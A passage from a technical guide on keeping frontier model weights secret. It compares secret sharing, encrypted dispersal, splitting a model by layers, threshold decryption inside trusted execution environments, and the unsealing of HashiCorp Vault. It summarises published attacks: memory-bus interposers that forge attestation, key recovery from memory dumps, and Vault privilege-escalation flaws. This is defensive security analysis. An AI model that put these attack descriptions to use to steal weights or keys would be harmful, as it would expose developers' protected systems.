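The methods described so far divide a 32-byte key, but they work on data of any length, including the 2 TB checkpoint. A developer can split the file without using a key, split only the key, or encrypt the file and give each custodian a piece of the ciphertext and a share of the key.

Shamir shares of the file would take up 10 TB, and any three custodians would together have to supply 6 TB to recover the weights. Creating the shares would also require two random coefficients for each byte of the file, or 4 TB of random data.

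### Rabin's information dispersal

Most of that storage is needed for secrecy. If the custodians only had to be able to recover the file after losing any two pieces, each piece could be a third as long as the file. *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (Michael Rabin, 1989) describes such a method, which breaks a file of length L into n pieces of length L/m, any m of which are enough to rebuild it. For the checkpoint, that means five pieces of 667 GB, or 3.33 TB in total.

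*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) outlines a simple version based on Reed–Solomon codes. The dealer takes three numbers from the file at a time and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the numbers are 7, 5 and 3, the polynomial is 7 + 5x + 3x², and the pieces are 4, 7, 5, 9 and 8 modulo 11. These are the same as the five Shamir shares of 7 in the earlier example, where the 5 and 3 were random numbers that hid the 7. Because the 5 and 3 are now part of the file, three pieces recover three numbers instead of one, but no random numbers hide them.

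Custodians 1 and 2 can narrow the 1,331 possible sets of three numbers to 11. The pieces also preserve patterns in the file, because wherever a set of three numbers repeats, every piece repeats too. Resch and Plank's *AONT-RS* illustrates this with an image file. Rabin suggested choosing the multipliers at random, but fresh multipliers for each set of three numbers would take up n times as much space as the file, or 10 TB for the checkpoint.

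### Dispersing the ciphertext

Krawczyk made dispersal secret by encrypting the file first:

1. The dealer encrypts the file under a fresh random key.
2. The dealer disperses the ciphertext into five fragments, any three of which rebuild it.
3. The dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme, also with a threshold of three.
4. Each custodian receives one fragment and one key share.

In the notation of *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025), each share has length |S|/t + |K|, where |S| is the length of the file, t is the number of shares needed to recover it, and |K| is the length of the key. Each custodian of the checkpoint therefore stores 667 GB plus 32 bytes. No scheme could shorten every share by more than those 32 bytes, because any three shares must together contain the whole file.

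Krawczyk's security proof shows that secrecy doesn't depend on hiding the ciphertext fragments. Suppose a program could use two custodians' shares to tell two possible checkpoints apart. An attacker with only the ciphertext could then disperse it into fragments, draw two random numbers in place of the key shares, and run the program. Shamir's scheme has perfect secrecy, so two real key shares would look no different from the random numbers, and the program would break the cipher. Because the attacker in this argument has the entire ciphertext, two dishonest custodians gain nothing by stealing the other three fragments.

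The developer can therefore leave the ciphertext in ordinary storage and give each custodian only a 32-byte key share. In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a model file format for similar conditions. They assume that an attacker has the whole file, and consider the file safe to distribute through public model hubs. The format encrypts each weight matrix under its own key, wraps those keys with a master key and signs the file's header. Their design relies on a trusted key server, but five custodians could hold shares of the master key instead.

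With this arrangement, the developer decides separately how many copies of the ciphertext to keep. To survive the loss of any two storage sites, the developer needs either three full copies, which take up 6 TB, or five fragments, which take up 3.33 TB. Full copies are simpler to use because a single site can supply the whole file.

Fragments also need protection against tampering. A Reed–Solomon decoder can correct one false fragment out of five. If the custodians can identify false fragments, they can discard two and rebuild the ciphertext from the other three. Krawczyk suggested that the dealer sign every fragment and key share. He also proposed protecting the shares with hash-based fingerprints spread among the custodians, which needs no signing key but requires an honest majority.

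### Ramp schemes and all-or-nothing transforms

A ramp scheme is a compromise between Shamir's scheme and plain dispersal. Each polynomial holds several numbers from the file and fewer random ones, so shares are shorter, but groups just below the threshold learn something about the file. For the five custodians, the dealer could combine two numbers from the file, 7 and 5, with one random number, 3, which again gives the polynomial 7 + 5x + 3x². Each custodian then stores 1 TB instead of 2 TB.

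One custodian alone learns nothing, because the random number masks both hidden numbers. But custodians 1 and 2 can combine their shares to cancel it out. Four times the first share minus the second is 16 − 7 = 9, which must equal three times the first hidden number plus twice the second. That leaves 11 of the 121 possible pairs. Krawczyk objected that we can measure how much information such a scheme leaks, but not how useful that information is to an attacker. For example, two custodians who suspected that the checkpoint was a copy of a model they already had could confirm it with a few such equations.

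An all-or-nothing transform, which Ron Rivest described in 1997, makes data unreadable to anyone who doesn't have all of it. In 2011, Resch and Plank presented a storage scheme, AONT-RS, that combines such a transform with Reed–Solomon coding and needs no key shares:

1. The dealer appends a known value to the file and encrypts both under a random key.
2. The dealer hashes the whole ciphertext, XORs the hash with the key, and appends the result to the ciphertext.
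3. The dealer cuts this package into three pieces and computes two more with a Reed–Solomon code.

Three custodians can rebuild the package, hash the ciphertext and XOR the hash with the appended value to get the key. They can check the known value to see whether the data is intact. Two custodians lack a third of the package, so they cannot compute the hash.

A serious drawback of this for model weights is that anyone who finds a complete copy of the package, for example on a forgotten backup disk, can read the model. With Krawczyk's scheme, a complete copy of the ciphertext cannot be decrypted without three key shares. The custodians can keep these shares in safes or tamper-resistant devices, away from the bulky fragments.

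| Design | Total stored | Read to recover | What two custodians can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares of the file | 10 TB | 6 TB | Nothing |
| Ramp shares of the file | 5 TB | 3 TB | One equation for every two numbers |
| Encrypted fragments and key shares | 3.33 TB | 2 TB | Nothing, unless they break the cipher |
| AONT-RS | 3.33 TB | 2 TB | Nothing, unless they break the cipher or hash |
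| Key shares and three full encrypted copies | 6 TB | 2 TB | Nothing, unless they break the cipher |

Computing time is a minor concern. Shor, Yadgar and colleagues ran several of these schemes on a single processor thread in *How to Best Share a Big Secret* (2018). AES encryption with Reed–Solomon coding handled 2,160 MB a second, a rate at which the checkpoint would take about 15 minutes. AONT-RS reached about 650 MB a second, or 51 minutes, because computing the hash was slow. A newer ramp scheme called secure RAID reached 1,890 MB a second when it packed eight data pieces with two random ones. All three are much faster than a one-gigabit link, which carries 125 MB a second. Once the tests included disks and networks, encryption outperformed secret sharing because secret sharing has more data to move.

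### The case for having no key

Sharing the weight file itself has two advantages. First, its secrecy doesn't depend on any cipher, so two custodians could keep their shares for fifty years and learn nothing, even if AES were broken. Second, there is no short key to steal. A thief would have to copy three 2 TB shares, which takes about 13 hours over a one-gigabit link, without any of the three custodians noticing. The size is less of an obstacle to physical theft, since a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket.

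The first advantage requires 4 TB of truly random data. Shor and colleagues measured 1.15 MB a second from Linux's source of environmental noise, so one machine would need 40 days. Intel's built-in generator produced 55 MB a second, or 20 hours for the checkpoint, but it passes its noise through a cryptographic function. A generator based on AES would take 20 minutes, but the secrecy of the shares would then depend on AES again. Shor and colleagues concluded that generating truly random data is too slow for real systems. That seems too strong for one archived checkpoint, since a developer can wait or use several machines, but it holds for a training cluster that saves a checkpoint every hour.

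To replace the weight file's shares later without changing the secret, the dealer must generate another 4 TB of random data and deliver 2 TB to each custodian, whereas new shares of a key total 160 bytes. Keeping perfect secrecy for the weight file also requires someone to carry the drives by hand instead of sending the shares over an encrypted connection.

Tampering is a greater danger when the dealer shares the weight file itself than when the file is encrypted. Suppose the dealer shares the file byte by byte in the 256-element field, and custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover it. Their Lagrange coefficients all equal 1, so if custodian 3 flips a bit in their share, the same bit flips in the recovered file. The usual two-byte number formats store a weight's sign in one bit, so custodian 3 can reverse the sign of any weight without knowing its value. AES-GCM would detect the change, but Shamir's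 scheme has no such check. The dealer can sign each share, which preserves perfect secrecy if each custodian keeps their signature private, but integrity then depends on the signature scheme.

Someone has to reassemble the weights to run the model at normal speed, however the stored file is protected. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that an attacker with physical access can read unencrypted weights from accelerator memory, even on chips designed for confidential computing. Computing on encrypted weights would avoid this, but Zhu and colleagues report that a single pass then takes several minutes for a model with about 100 million parameters, and the checkpoint has ten thousand times as many. Sharing the file therefore makes most sense for archiving a model that nobody expects to run in the coming decades.

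### A thief who already has the ciphertext

The main argument against sharing only the key is that a thief can copy the ciphertext now and look for the key later. Three key shares total 96 bytes, so an intruder on the machine where the custodians combine them can send out the whole key in one short message. Stealing a weight file rebuilt from shares would mean moving 2 TB. A future attack on AES would also expose the weights in the stolen ciphertext.

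The developer can reduce this risk by restricting access to the ciphertext, even though the cipher is meant to protect the weights when the file is public. Giving the fragments to the custodians adds more protection, because a thief who hasn't found a complete copy must take 667 GB from each of three places. But the dealer's machine still holds the complete ciphertext before dispersal, as does the recovery machine later.

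Krawczyk noted another drawback of sharing a key. Once the holders have reconstructed it, anyone who learns it can read every message encrypted under it, past or future. The dealer should therefore share a separate data key for each checkpoint. If the holders instead share one wrapping key for all checkpoints and reconstruct it to open the oldest, they expose the newest too.

For a checkpoint in regular use, these risks don't justify the overhead of sharing the file. Encrypting the file and sharing the key protects the weights almost as well against the theft of stored shares, and the developer can still disperse the ciphertext.

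### Dividing the model by layers

Giving each party some layers of the model differs from secret sharing because each piece consists of readable weights. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed this as an alternative that requires less computation than working on encrypted or secret-shared weights. They put the overhead per multiplication at more than 1,000-fold for encrypted weights and 24-fold for secret-shared weights. In their example, one party runs the first layer and sends the results to another, who runs the rest. Neither can run the model alone, so unlike splitting a key, this method keeps control divided while the model is running.

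The security of splitting a model's layers among several parties depends on how much training it takes to replace the missing layers, which Martic and colleagues called the model completion problem. They measured this as a fraction of the original training by resetting parts of image classifiers and game-playing agents, then retraining them with the original data or game environment. Two image classifiers needed about 40% of the original training to regain their full performance, and often much less to regain part of it. The number of missing parameters made little difference to the amount of training needed, while the type and position of the missing layer mattered more. Martic and colleagues stressed that these figures were upper limits, because an attacker might find a faster way to retrain.

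Later work on language models shows that some missing layers are easy to replace. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to recover the final projection layer of several OpenAI models from their responses to queries, with no retraining. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) hid only the last decoder layer of Llama2-70B and trained a replacement on the model's answers. The copy scored 99% as high as the original on a test of everyday physical reasoning, but 72% and 40% as high on two tests of factual knowledge. Hiding the first two layers instead protected the model against their attacks about as well as hiding all of it.

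An attacker may not need to replace the missing layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B and repaired the damage with a little extra training on a single accelerator. The model's scores on question-answering tests hardly fell, although removing any layers hurt its reasoning performance.

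Dividing the weight file gives even less protection under a 3-of-5 rule. For any three custodians to have every layer between them, at least three people must hold each layer, which takes 6 TB of storage. The padlock method described earlier does this with ten parts, each missing from one pair of custodians. If the parts are equal in size, one custodian can read 60% of the weights and two can read 90%. Nine of the ten pairs have the part with the earliest layers and lack only later layers, which the experiments on language models suggest are easier to replace or do without.

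## What is exposed when the key is reassembled

Secret sharing protects a key only while the key is split into shares. Once three custodians combine their shares to decrypt the checkpoint, the whole key is in one machine's memory, where an intruder can copy it.

### One load of the checkpoint

Suppose the custodians share one wrapping key that protects the data keys of all the developer's checkpoints, and a team needs the 2 TB checkpoint for a test. Without special precautions, the load goes like this:

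1. Three custodians unlock their shares on their own devices. Each share is now in a device's memory, and perhaps on its clipboard too.
2. The devices send the shares over encrypted connections. If a company proxy ends the encryption early, the shares pass through it in readable form.
3. The combining host computes the wrapping key. Its memory now holds three shares and the key.
4. The host unwraps the data key, which AES expands into 240 bytes of round keys.
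5. The host decrypts the chunks one after another, so plaintext weights pass through its memory and sometimes through temporary files.
6. The host copies the weights to the accelerators, which keep them in memory for as long as the model runs.

Steps 3 to 5 can leave copies that outlast the program. The operating system may move pages of memory to a swap file on disk. A crash dump or a virtual machine snapshot saves the contents of memory, and a server that logs full requests for debugging also records the shares. A thief who gets the disk or the log months later doesn't need to have been on the machine during the load. An AES key is easy to find in a memory dump, because the round keys follow from one another by a published rule and a program can test every position in the dump. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, lists memory dumps as one way insiders steal model weights.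 It also warns of cold boot attacks, in which an attacker restarts a machine and reads what remains in its memory chips.

### What one capture opens

The three secrets on the host differ greatly in value. The times below assume software that erases each secret as soon as it can and decrypts the file on one processor thread, at the rate given earlier for AES with Reed–Solomon coding.

| Captured secret | Size | What it opens | Time in memory | With threshold decryption |
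|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping key | 32 bytes | Every checkpoint under that key, past and future | Under a second | Never on the host |
| Data key | 32 bytes | One checkpoint | About 15 minutes | Still on the host |
| Plaintext weights | 2 TB | One model | As long as the model runs | Still on the host and accelerators |

A cluster that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints. A thief who captures the wrapping key can decrypt every checkpoint whose ciphertext they can get, including new ones saved before the developer changes the key.

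Threshold decryption removes this first exposure. The custodians keep their shares and apply them separately to the wrapped data key, and the host combines the three results to recover the data key without reassembling the wrapping key. An intruder on the host then gets one checkpoint for each request that three custodians approve. The data key and the weights are still exposed, because the host needs the key to run AES and the accelerators compute with the weights. Threshold decryption also doesn't protect against a copy of the wrapping key that someone made when it was created.

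The developer could get a similar limit by splitting every data key separately. Each custodian would store 2,160 shares, which take up only 69 kB. However, the training cluster would have to act as dealer every hour and deliver five new shares each time, which a public wrapping key avoids.

The key is also quicker to steal than the weights because it is far smaller. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, proposes keeping the weights in isolated networks and using hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave. With a cap of about 63 kB a second, copying 2 TB of weights would take a year, but copying a 32-byte key would take half a millisecond.

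A rate cap therefore protects plaintext weights but not keys, and a stolen key is useful to a thief who can also get the ciphertext. Under the draft, operators carry large files between sites on encrypted drives. Someone who steals a drive in transit needs only the key to decrypt it, which is a good reason to keep that key split.

### Reassembly inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove to others which code it runs. Even the operating system cannot read its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model inside one. In its reference design, a key service holds the wrapping key and releases a data key only to a TEE that has proved its identity. Five custodians can take the place of that service:

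1. The TEE starts the recovery program and generates a fresh key pair. The private half never leaves the TEE.
2. Each custodian sends a random challenge. The processor signs an attestation document that contains the challenge, the TEE's public key and a measurement, which is a hash of the program.
3. Each custodian checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the one they approved.
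4. Each custodian encrypts their share under the TEE's public key and sends it.
5. The TEE decrypts three shares, computes the wrapping key, unwraps the data key, and erases the shares and the wrapping key.

Only encrypted shares reach the proxy, the host's operating system and its logs. The TEE's key pair should be post-quantum, because an eavesdropper can store these shares and try to decrypt them later, as with the shares the dealer originally sent.

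Having each custodian check the attestation separately also fixes a weakness of the single key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account and can then gain permission to decrypt the weights with one change to the key service's policy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers that its protected hardware does not stop. With a split key, the intruder has to corrupt or deceive three custodians. That is much harder only if the custodians don't all run the same checking program from the same update server.

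A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so the custodians also need to know what they are approving. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the published source code and confirms that the results are identical. They also warn against leaving retired versions on the approved list. An attacker can start an old version with a known flaw, obtain a genuine attestation for it, and exploit the flaw to read the key. Custodians should refuse any TEE in debug mode for the same reason.

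For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs the weights. A split key is likewise unavailable by default, because no machine can decrypt anything until three custodians respond. Software loses this protection if it retains the recovered key, as HashiCorp's Vault does by keeping its root key in memory after operators enter their shares.

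A key can stay in memory after a program tries to erase it. A compiler may delete the instruction that overwrites the key if the program never reads that memory again, and languages such as Python can leave copies that the programmer cannot reach. A small recovery program in a lower-level language can use an erasure function that the compiler must keep. It can also switch off crash dumps and lock its memory so that the operating system doesn't swap it to disk. Shutting the machine down after each recovery removes most of what remains.

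### Decrypting only in the accelerator

A TEE on the main processor still holds the data key and the plaintext weights before passing the weights on. The SL5 draft goes further and requires the weights to stay encrypted from their origin until they are inside the accelerator. The accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory before it decrypts anything, and encrypts whatever it sends back. It keeps its keys in a separate secure component that the host cannot read. The draft also calls for tamper protection wherever plaintext exists, which may include erasing the data when the hardware detects an attack.

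If the custodians encrypted their shares to such an accelerator, the host would never hold any of the three secrets. Current products don't meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a TEE in the main processor. They also describe how a compromised host can extract data by combining individually permitted operations, an attack for which commercial hardware has no defence.

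According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell's confidential mode encrypts the link from processor to accelerator and the links between accelerators, and an accelerator releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. However, a 2 TB model has to be spread over several accelerators, and according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer cannot yet verify the software that manages the shared connections or the tables that route data through them.

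An administrator can read decrypted weights from ordinary memory. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, tested a small NVIDIA computer whose processor and accelerator share memory. A user with administrator rights recovered every byte of three small models' weights without exploiting any flaw. In Naskar's proposed design, the accelerator decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time as needed, so the shared memory contains only ciphertext. The hardware wipes the plaintext and the key whenever it switches to another program. Naskar projects a loss of only 1.6% of memory bandwidth, but nobody has manufactured the chip. Another drawback is that the accelerator needs the data key whenever the model is running, not only while the file loads.

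### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells software for TEEs, released an open standard for releasing keys only to machines that pass attestation. As Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer signs a manifest that lists the conditions a machine must meet. A key broker sends the machine a single-use challenge and checks the attestation from its processor and, if the manifest requires it, from its accelerator. The broker then encrypts the key so that only the attested program can read it.

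OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demo instead runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the accelerator's cryptographic checks. Passing them confirms that the release logic works as written, but a developer still has to test the real hardware.

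OPAQUE's Imran Siddique also acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that if an approved program has a function that exports weights, attestation does not remove it. The standard also requires a running program to renew its authorization regularly, and to stop serving and wipe its key if the authorization lapses. Siddique notes that Python code alone cannot establish that the memory is empty. Renewal also depends on the program following these rules, so it cannot recall a key that an intruder has already copied.

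In the exchange Pogorelec describes, a single broker releases the key. To remove that single point of failure, a developer would have to divide the broker's role among the custodians, as in the five steps above.

### When the attestation is false

If custodians rely on attestation, a forged attestation can defeat the threshold. Three honest, careful custodians would all accept the same forged document as valid and encrypt their shares to the attacker's key. Raising the threshold to five would not help, because the additional custodians would accept it too.

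The TEE.fail attack of October 2025 used an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots and records the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) put the interposer's cost at under $1,000. The attack broke the confidentiality of encrypted memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn about the contents by comparing ciphertexts. Researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to pass off unprotected NVIDIA accelerators as protected ones. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protection, and a microcode update cannot repair the memory encryption.

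Freshness is also not guaranteed, so a processor can decrypt its memory without being able to tell whether the contents are current. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops selected memory writes, leaving the processor to continue with old data. On Intel servers, they used it to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. An attacker can install the device in minutes, but also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

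Some attacks on AMD processors need no physical access, so physical security doesn't stop an intruder who already administers the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, can redirect memory traffic during start-up so that key protections are never set up. The hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. With *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces in the processor's cache.

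An attacker may also exploit a genuine attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary internet encryption. An attacker could divert such a connection to a compromised machine while the client's check still indicated a legitimate one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

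The custodians can reduce these risks by approving one particular machine as well as one program. The developer records the identity of the machine's processor when installing the machine in a guarded room, and the custodians reject attestations from any other processor. An attacker then has to compromise the approved machine, because keys extracted from a different server are useless. For an archive that the developer opens twice a year, the custodians can also bring their shares to an offline machine in person, which makes the TEE a second safeguard instead of the only basis for their trust.

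### Why split the key if the model runs unencrypted?

Threshold decryption does not protect the running copy of a model. The plaintext weights stay in accelerator memory while the model is in use, and an attacker who can read that memory does not need the key.

Most copies are not running, though. Of the 2,160 checkpoints from the 90-day training run, the developer may serve only one. The rest stay in storage, along with backups and finished models that the developer chose not to release. No accelerator holds their weights, so a thief has to obtain both the ciphertext and a key. A split key protects these files except during the few minutes a year when somebody opens one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that an insecure backup can defeat a model's confidentiality, so backups need this protection even when a copy of the same model is running in a well-defended TEE.

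An unreleased model may still be in use. Thiergart and colleagues expect more and more of frontier models' value to come from research inside the company. Running a model on such research all day exposes its weights to the same kinds of attack as serving it to the public, although the developer can isolate its network more strictly.

The argument for splitting the key also depends on keeping the archive separate from the serving system. Serving machines restart too often to wait for three custodians, so they usually get their keys from an automatic service. If that service can use the archive's wrapping key, an intruder who controls the service can open every stored checkpoint without any custodian's consent. The developer should therefore encrypt deployed models under a different wrapping key, so that the service can open only those models.

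## Unsealing HashiCorp Vault with key shares

HashiCorp Vault is a server program that can hold the archive's wrapping key, and by default uses Shamir's scheme to control who can start it. Companies mostly use Vault to store passwords, access tokens and encryption keys for other programs. It can also encrypt data on request, which HashiCorp's *Transit secrets engine* calls "cryptography as a service". For large files, HashiCorp recommends that the client encrypt the file itself and ask Vault only to generate the data key or decrypt a wrapped one, so the 2 TB checkpoint never passes through Vault.

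### From three shares to the weights

A Vault server starts in a sealed state. It can reach its stored data but cannot decrypt any of it, and it accepts only requests to unseal it or report its status. Vault keeps its encryption keys in the same storage as the data, so it has to encrypt those keys too, and the last key in the chain must come from outside. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* describes the first four links below, and the last two are the envelope encryption of the checkpoint:

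1. Three key shares give the unseal key.
2. The unseal key decrypts the root key.
3. The root key decrypts the keyring, a set of encryption keys.
4. The keyring decrypts Vault's stored data, including the wrapping key.
5. The wrapping key decrypts the checkpoint's data key.
6. The data key decrypts the weights on the machine that loads them.

Some HashiCorp pages describe the shares as pieces of the root key, but the shares reconstruct an unseal key, which then decrypts the root key. The extra layers of keys let Vault replace the shares without re-encrypting everything it stores.

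The seal protects well against someone who steals the storage, because a stolen disk or backup contains only ciphertext and decrypting it requires three key shares. HashiCorp says it knows of cases in which intruders copied Vault's storage and failed to break the encryption, though this is the vendor's own account.

### Initialising, unsealing and rekeying

An operator sets up Vault once by running `vault operator init`. HashiCorp's *operator init* lists defaults of five shares and a threshold of three, as in the running case. Vault generates the keys, splits the unseal key and returns the five shares with an initial root token. A token is a credential that Vault checks with each request, and a root token has full administrative rights.

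To unseal the server, three custodians enter their shares one at a time, in any order and from different computers if needed. The server keeps the shares until it has enough, so the first share may stay in memory for hours if the other custodians are slow. The custodians must unseal each server in a cluster separately, so they make nine entries to unseal three servers after a power cut.

A server stays unsealed until someone seals it, it restarts, or its storage fails beyond recovery. Sealing deletes the root key from memory and takes only one operator with root privileges, so an operator who notices an intruder can shut off access to the keys without waiting for colleagues. A malicious administrator could also seal the server, making the weights unavailable until three custodians respond.

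If a custodian leaves or loses a share, the others can replace the whole set. HashiCorp's *operator rekey* describes the procedure, which needs an unsealed Vault but no downtime:

1. An operator starts the rekeying and chooses the new number of shares and the new threshold. Vault returns a nonce that identifies this operation.
2. Three custodians enter their current shares together with the nonce.
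3. Vault returns the new shares.
4. If the operator chose the verification option, the custodians enter the new shares to confirm that they work before Vault retires the old ones.

The custodians should compare the nonce with the one the operator announced, so that they don't authorise a rekeying that someone else started. They should also check the new threshold, because three of them could approve a rekeying that lets a single share unseal Vault.

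Rekeying doesn't protect old backups of Vault. A backup made before the rekey still contains the root key encrypted under the old unseal key, and three of the old shares can decrypt it. Rekeying also doesn't replace the wrapping key or the data keys. In HashiCorp's older documentation, changing the key that encrypts stored data is a separate operation called rotation.

### What the quorum controls

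The custodians control whether the server can start, and they authorise a few administrative changes. They don't take part in ordinary decryption:

| Action | What Vault requires |
|---|---|
| Unseal a server | Three shares |
| Replace the shares or generate a root token by quorum | Three shares and, since version 2.0.0, a valid token |
| Unwrap a checkpoint's data key | One token with permission |
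| Seal a running server | One operator with root privileges |

If the custodians unseal Vault on the first day of the 90-day training run and Vault does not restart, anyone with a suitable token can unwrap all 2,160 data keys, and no custodian has to approve or know about it. If every decryption required a quorum, a stolen token would be useless until three custodians approved a particular request.

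Vault Enterprise, the paid edition, comes closer to this with a feature called control groups. HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization* explains that a request first produces only a temporary token, which the requester can exchange for the result once the required people approve the request. A developer could require three approvals for every data key. But the server's software enforces this rule, and the server already has all the keys it needs to decrypt. An intruder who controls that software can therefore ignore the rule, whereas an intruder at a sealed server cannot decrypt anything without the shares.

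A developer who opens the archive only twice a year can instead give it a separate Vault and keep that Vault sealed between uses. For each use, three custodians unseal the Vault, an operator unwraps one data key, and someone reseals the Vault. The session should be short because one token can unwrap every other data key while the Vault is unsealed.

A sealed Vault cannot wrap new data keys, which is awkward for a training cluster that saves a checkpoint every hour. If the wrapping key is an RSA pair, the cluster can wrap data keys with the public key while Vault stays sealed. However, anyone who copied the encrypted files might later be able to decrypt them with a quantum computer.

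### Auto-unseal and recovery keys

Many companies don't want to wake three people whenever a server restarts at night. With auto-unseal, an outside service or device decrypts the root key when Vault starts. This is usually a cloud provider's key management service or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that keeps keys inside it. HashiCorp says auto-unseal is the better experience for most users.

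For model weights, auto-unseal removes the custodians' control over unsealing. Anyone who can restart the approved server gets an unsealed Vault, and anyone with a copy of Vault's storage needs only permission to use the outside key to decrypt it. HashiCorp's *Sealing best practices* advises limiting that permission to Vault's own machines and logging every use of the key. It also notes that the company must trust the cloud provider. A hardware security module avoids relying on the provider, but Vault needs a PIN to use the module, and the company must protect that PIN.

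A Vault with auto-unseal still issues shares, by default five with a threshold of three, but they are shares of a recovery key. Three holders can authorise actions such as generating a root token, but they cannot decrypt the root key, so they cannot unseal Vault if the outside service fails. The change is easy to miss when a company switches an existing Vault to auto-unseal, because the old unseal shares become the recovery shares. Custodians keep the same strings but can no longer use them to unseal the current Vault.

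If someone permanently deletes the outside key, the company loses the data, and backups don't help because their root key is encrypted under the same outside key. In March 2022 a user posted *Deleted the encryption key, how to recover?* on HashiCorp's forum after deleting the key from Microsoft's Azure key service. Vault returned a key-not-found error and failed to unseal.

Vault Enterprise can reduce this risk by encrypting the root key separately under two or three outside keys, any one of which can start the server. HashiCorp recommends choosing services that are unlikely to fail together, such as two cloud providers. This works like keeping extra copies of a key. If each outside key independently has a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of misuse, using two instead of one cuts the chance of losing every key from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance that a thief can use at least one from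 5% to 9.75%. Vault cannot require both keys, and it cannot combine outside keys with Shamir shares in this arrangement.

### The terminal that shows every share

Vault is the dealer, so it holds the whole unseal key when it creates the shares. By default, the person who initialises Vault can reconstruct the key too. A training guide, KodeKloud's *HashiCorp Certified*, warns that a single operator who runs the command without encryption receives every share in plaintext. The shares may also remain in the terminal's history or a screen recording. The 3-of-5 rule then depends on that operator's honesty and on how thoroughly they deleted the copies.

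Vault can encrypt each share to its holder with PGP, a public-key encryption program. The operator supplies five public keys, and Vault returns the five encrypted shares in the same order. A separate option encrypts the root token. The operator can still cheat by substituting their own public keys for three of the custodians' keys. Each custodian should therefore decrypt their share immediately, and the group should test the shares in a trial unsealing before anyone stores a real wrapping key. Every share must be used in at least one trial, so five custodians need two trials.

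PGP usually relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which may not stay secure, so the custodians should delete any emails containing encrypted shares or collect the ciphertexts in person. HashiCorp also recommends quarterly unsealing drills and a procedure for replacing shares when staff leave.

### Memory and cache

A running Vault has the root key in its memory, and HashiCorp's *Security model* places attackers who can inspect that memory outside Vault's threat model. It also excludes attackers who can change the storage at will, since they could delete everything or restore an older state.

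Vault can lock its memory so that the operating system doesn't copy keys to a swap file, but the official container images stopped requiring the permission for this in version 2.0.2. HashiCorp's *Important changes* advises operators to run Vault on machines with swap switched off or encrypted.

Until 2023, Vault's share-handling code also leaked information through the processor's cache because it used table lookups like those in Privy's library. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-10* (2023), an attacker who observed many unsealings could narrow the search for the shares. Versions 1.13.1, 1.12.5 and 1.11.9 removed the lookups behind this flaw, CVE-2023-25000. HashiCorp was unsure whether the attack was practical. A Vault that custodians unseal a few times a year would give an attacker very few observations.

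### Ways around the custodians

Flaws elsewhere in Vault have been more serious. In August 2025 the security company Cyata published nine, which HashiCorp had already fixed. Some helped an attacker guess passwords, get past a second login factor or impersonate another machine. Another let an administrator gain root privileges because two parts of Vault interpreted the same policy name differently. The last let a root user run any program on the server.

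None of these steps needed a key share. An attacker who completed them on an unsealed server could use the wrapping key however they liked. Cyata also found that such an attacker could write their own control group files to send requests that the audit log doesn't record, or delete the stored file that Vault needs to recover its encryption key. If that file were deleted and had no backup, all five custodians together could not decrypt the data.

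The full attack chain depended on how a company had set up its Vault. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025), an attacker could run code on the server only with permission to change the audit log settings, and only if a directory had been configured for plugins, which are add-on programs. These conditions should only slightly reassure a developer guarding weights, because the attacker described is a single privileged operator, whom a quorum is supposed to restrain.

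HashiCorp's fix, which blocked audit logs from being written to the plugin directory, was also incomplete. Its *HCSEC-2026-16* (2026) disclosed in July that an older setting bypassed the block. In October, HashiCorp disclosed a different way to run code on the server, through plugin entries in a restored backup.

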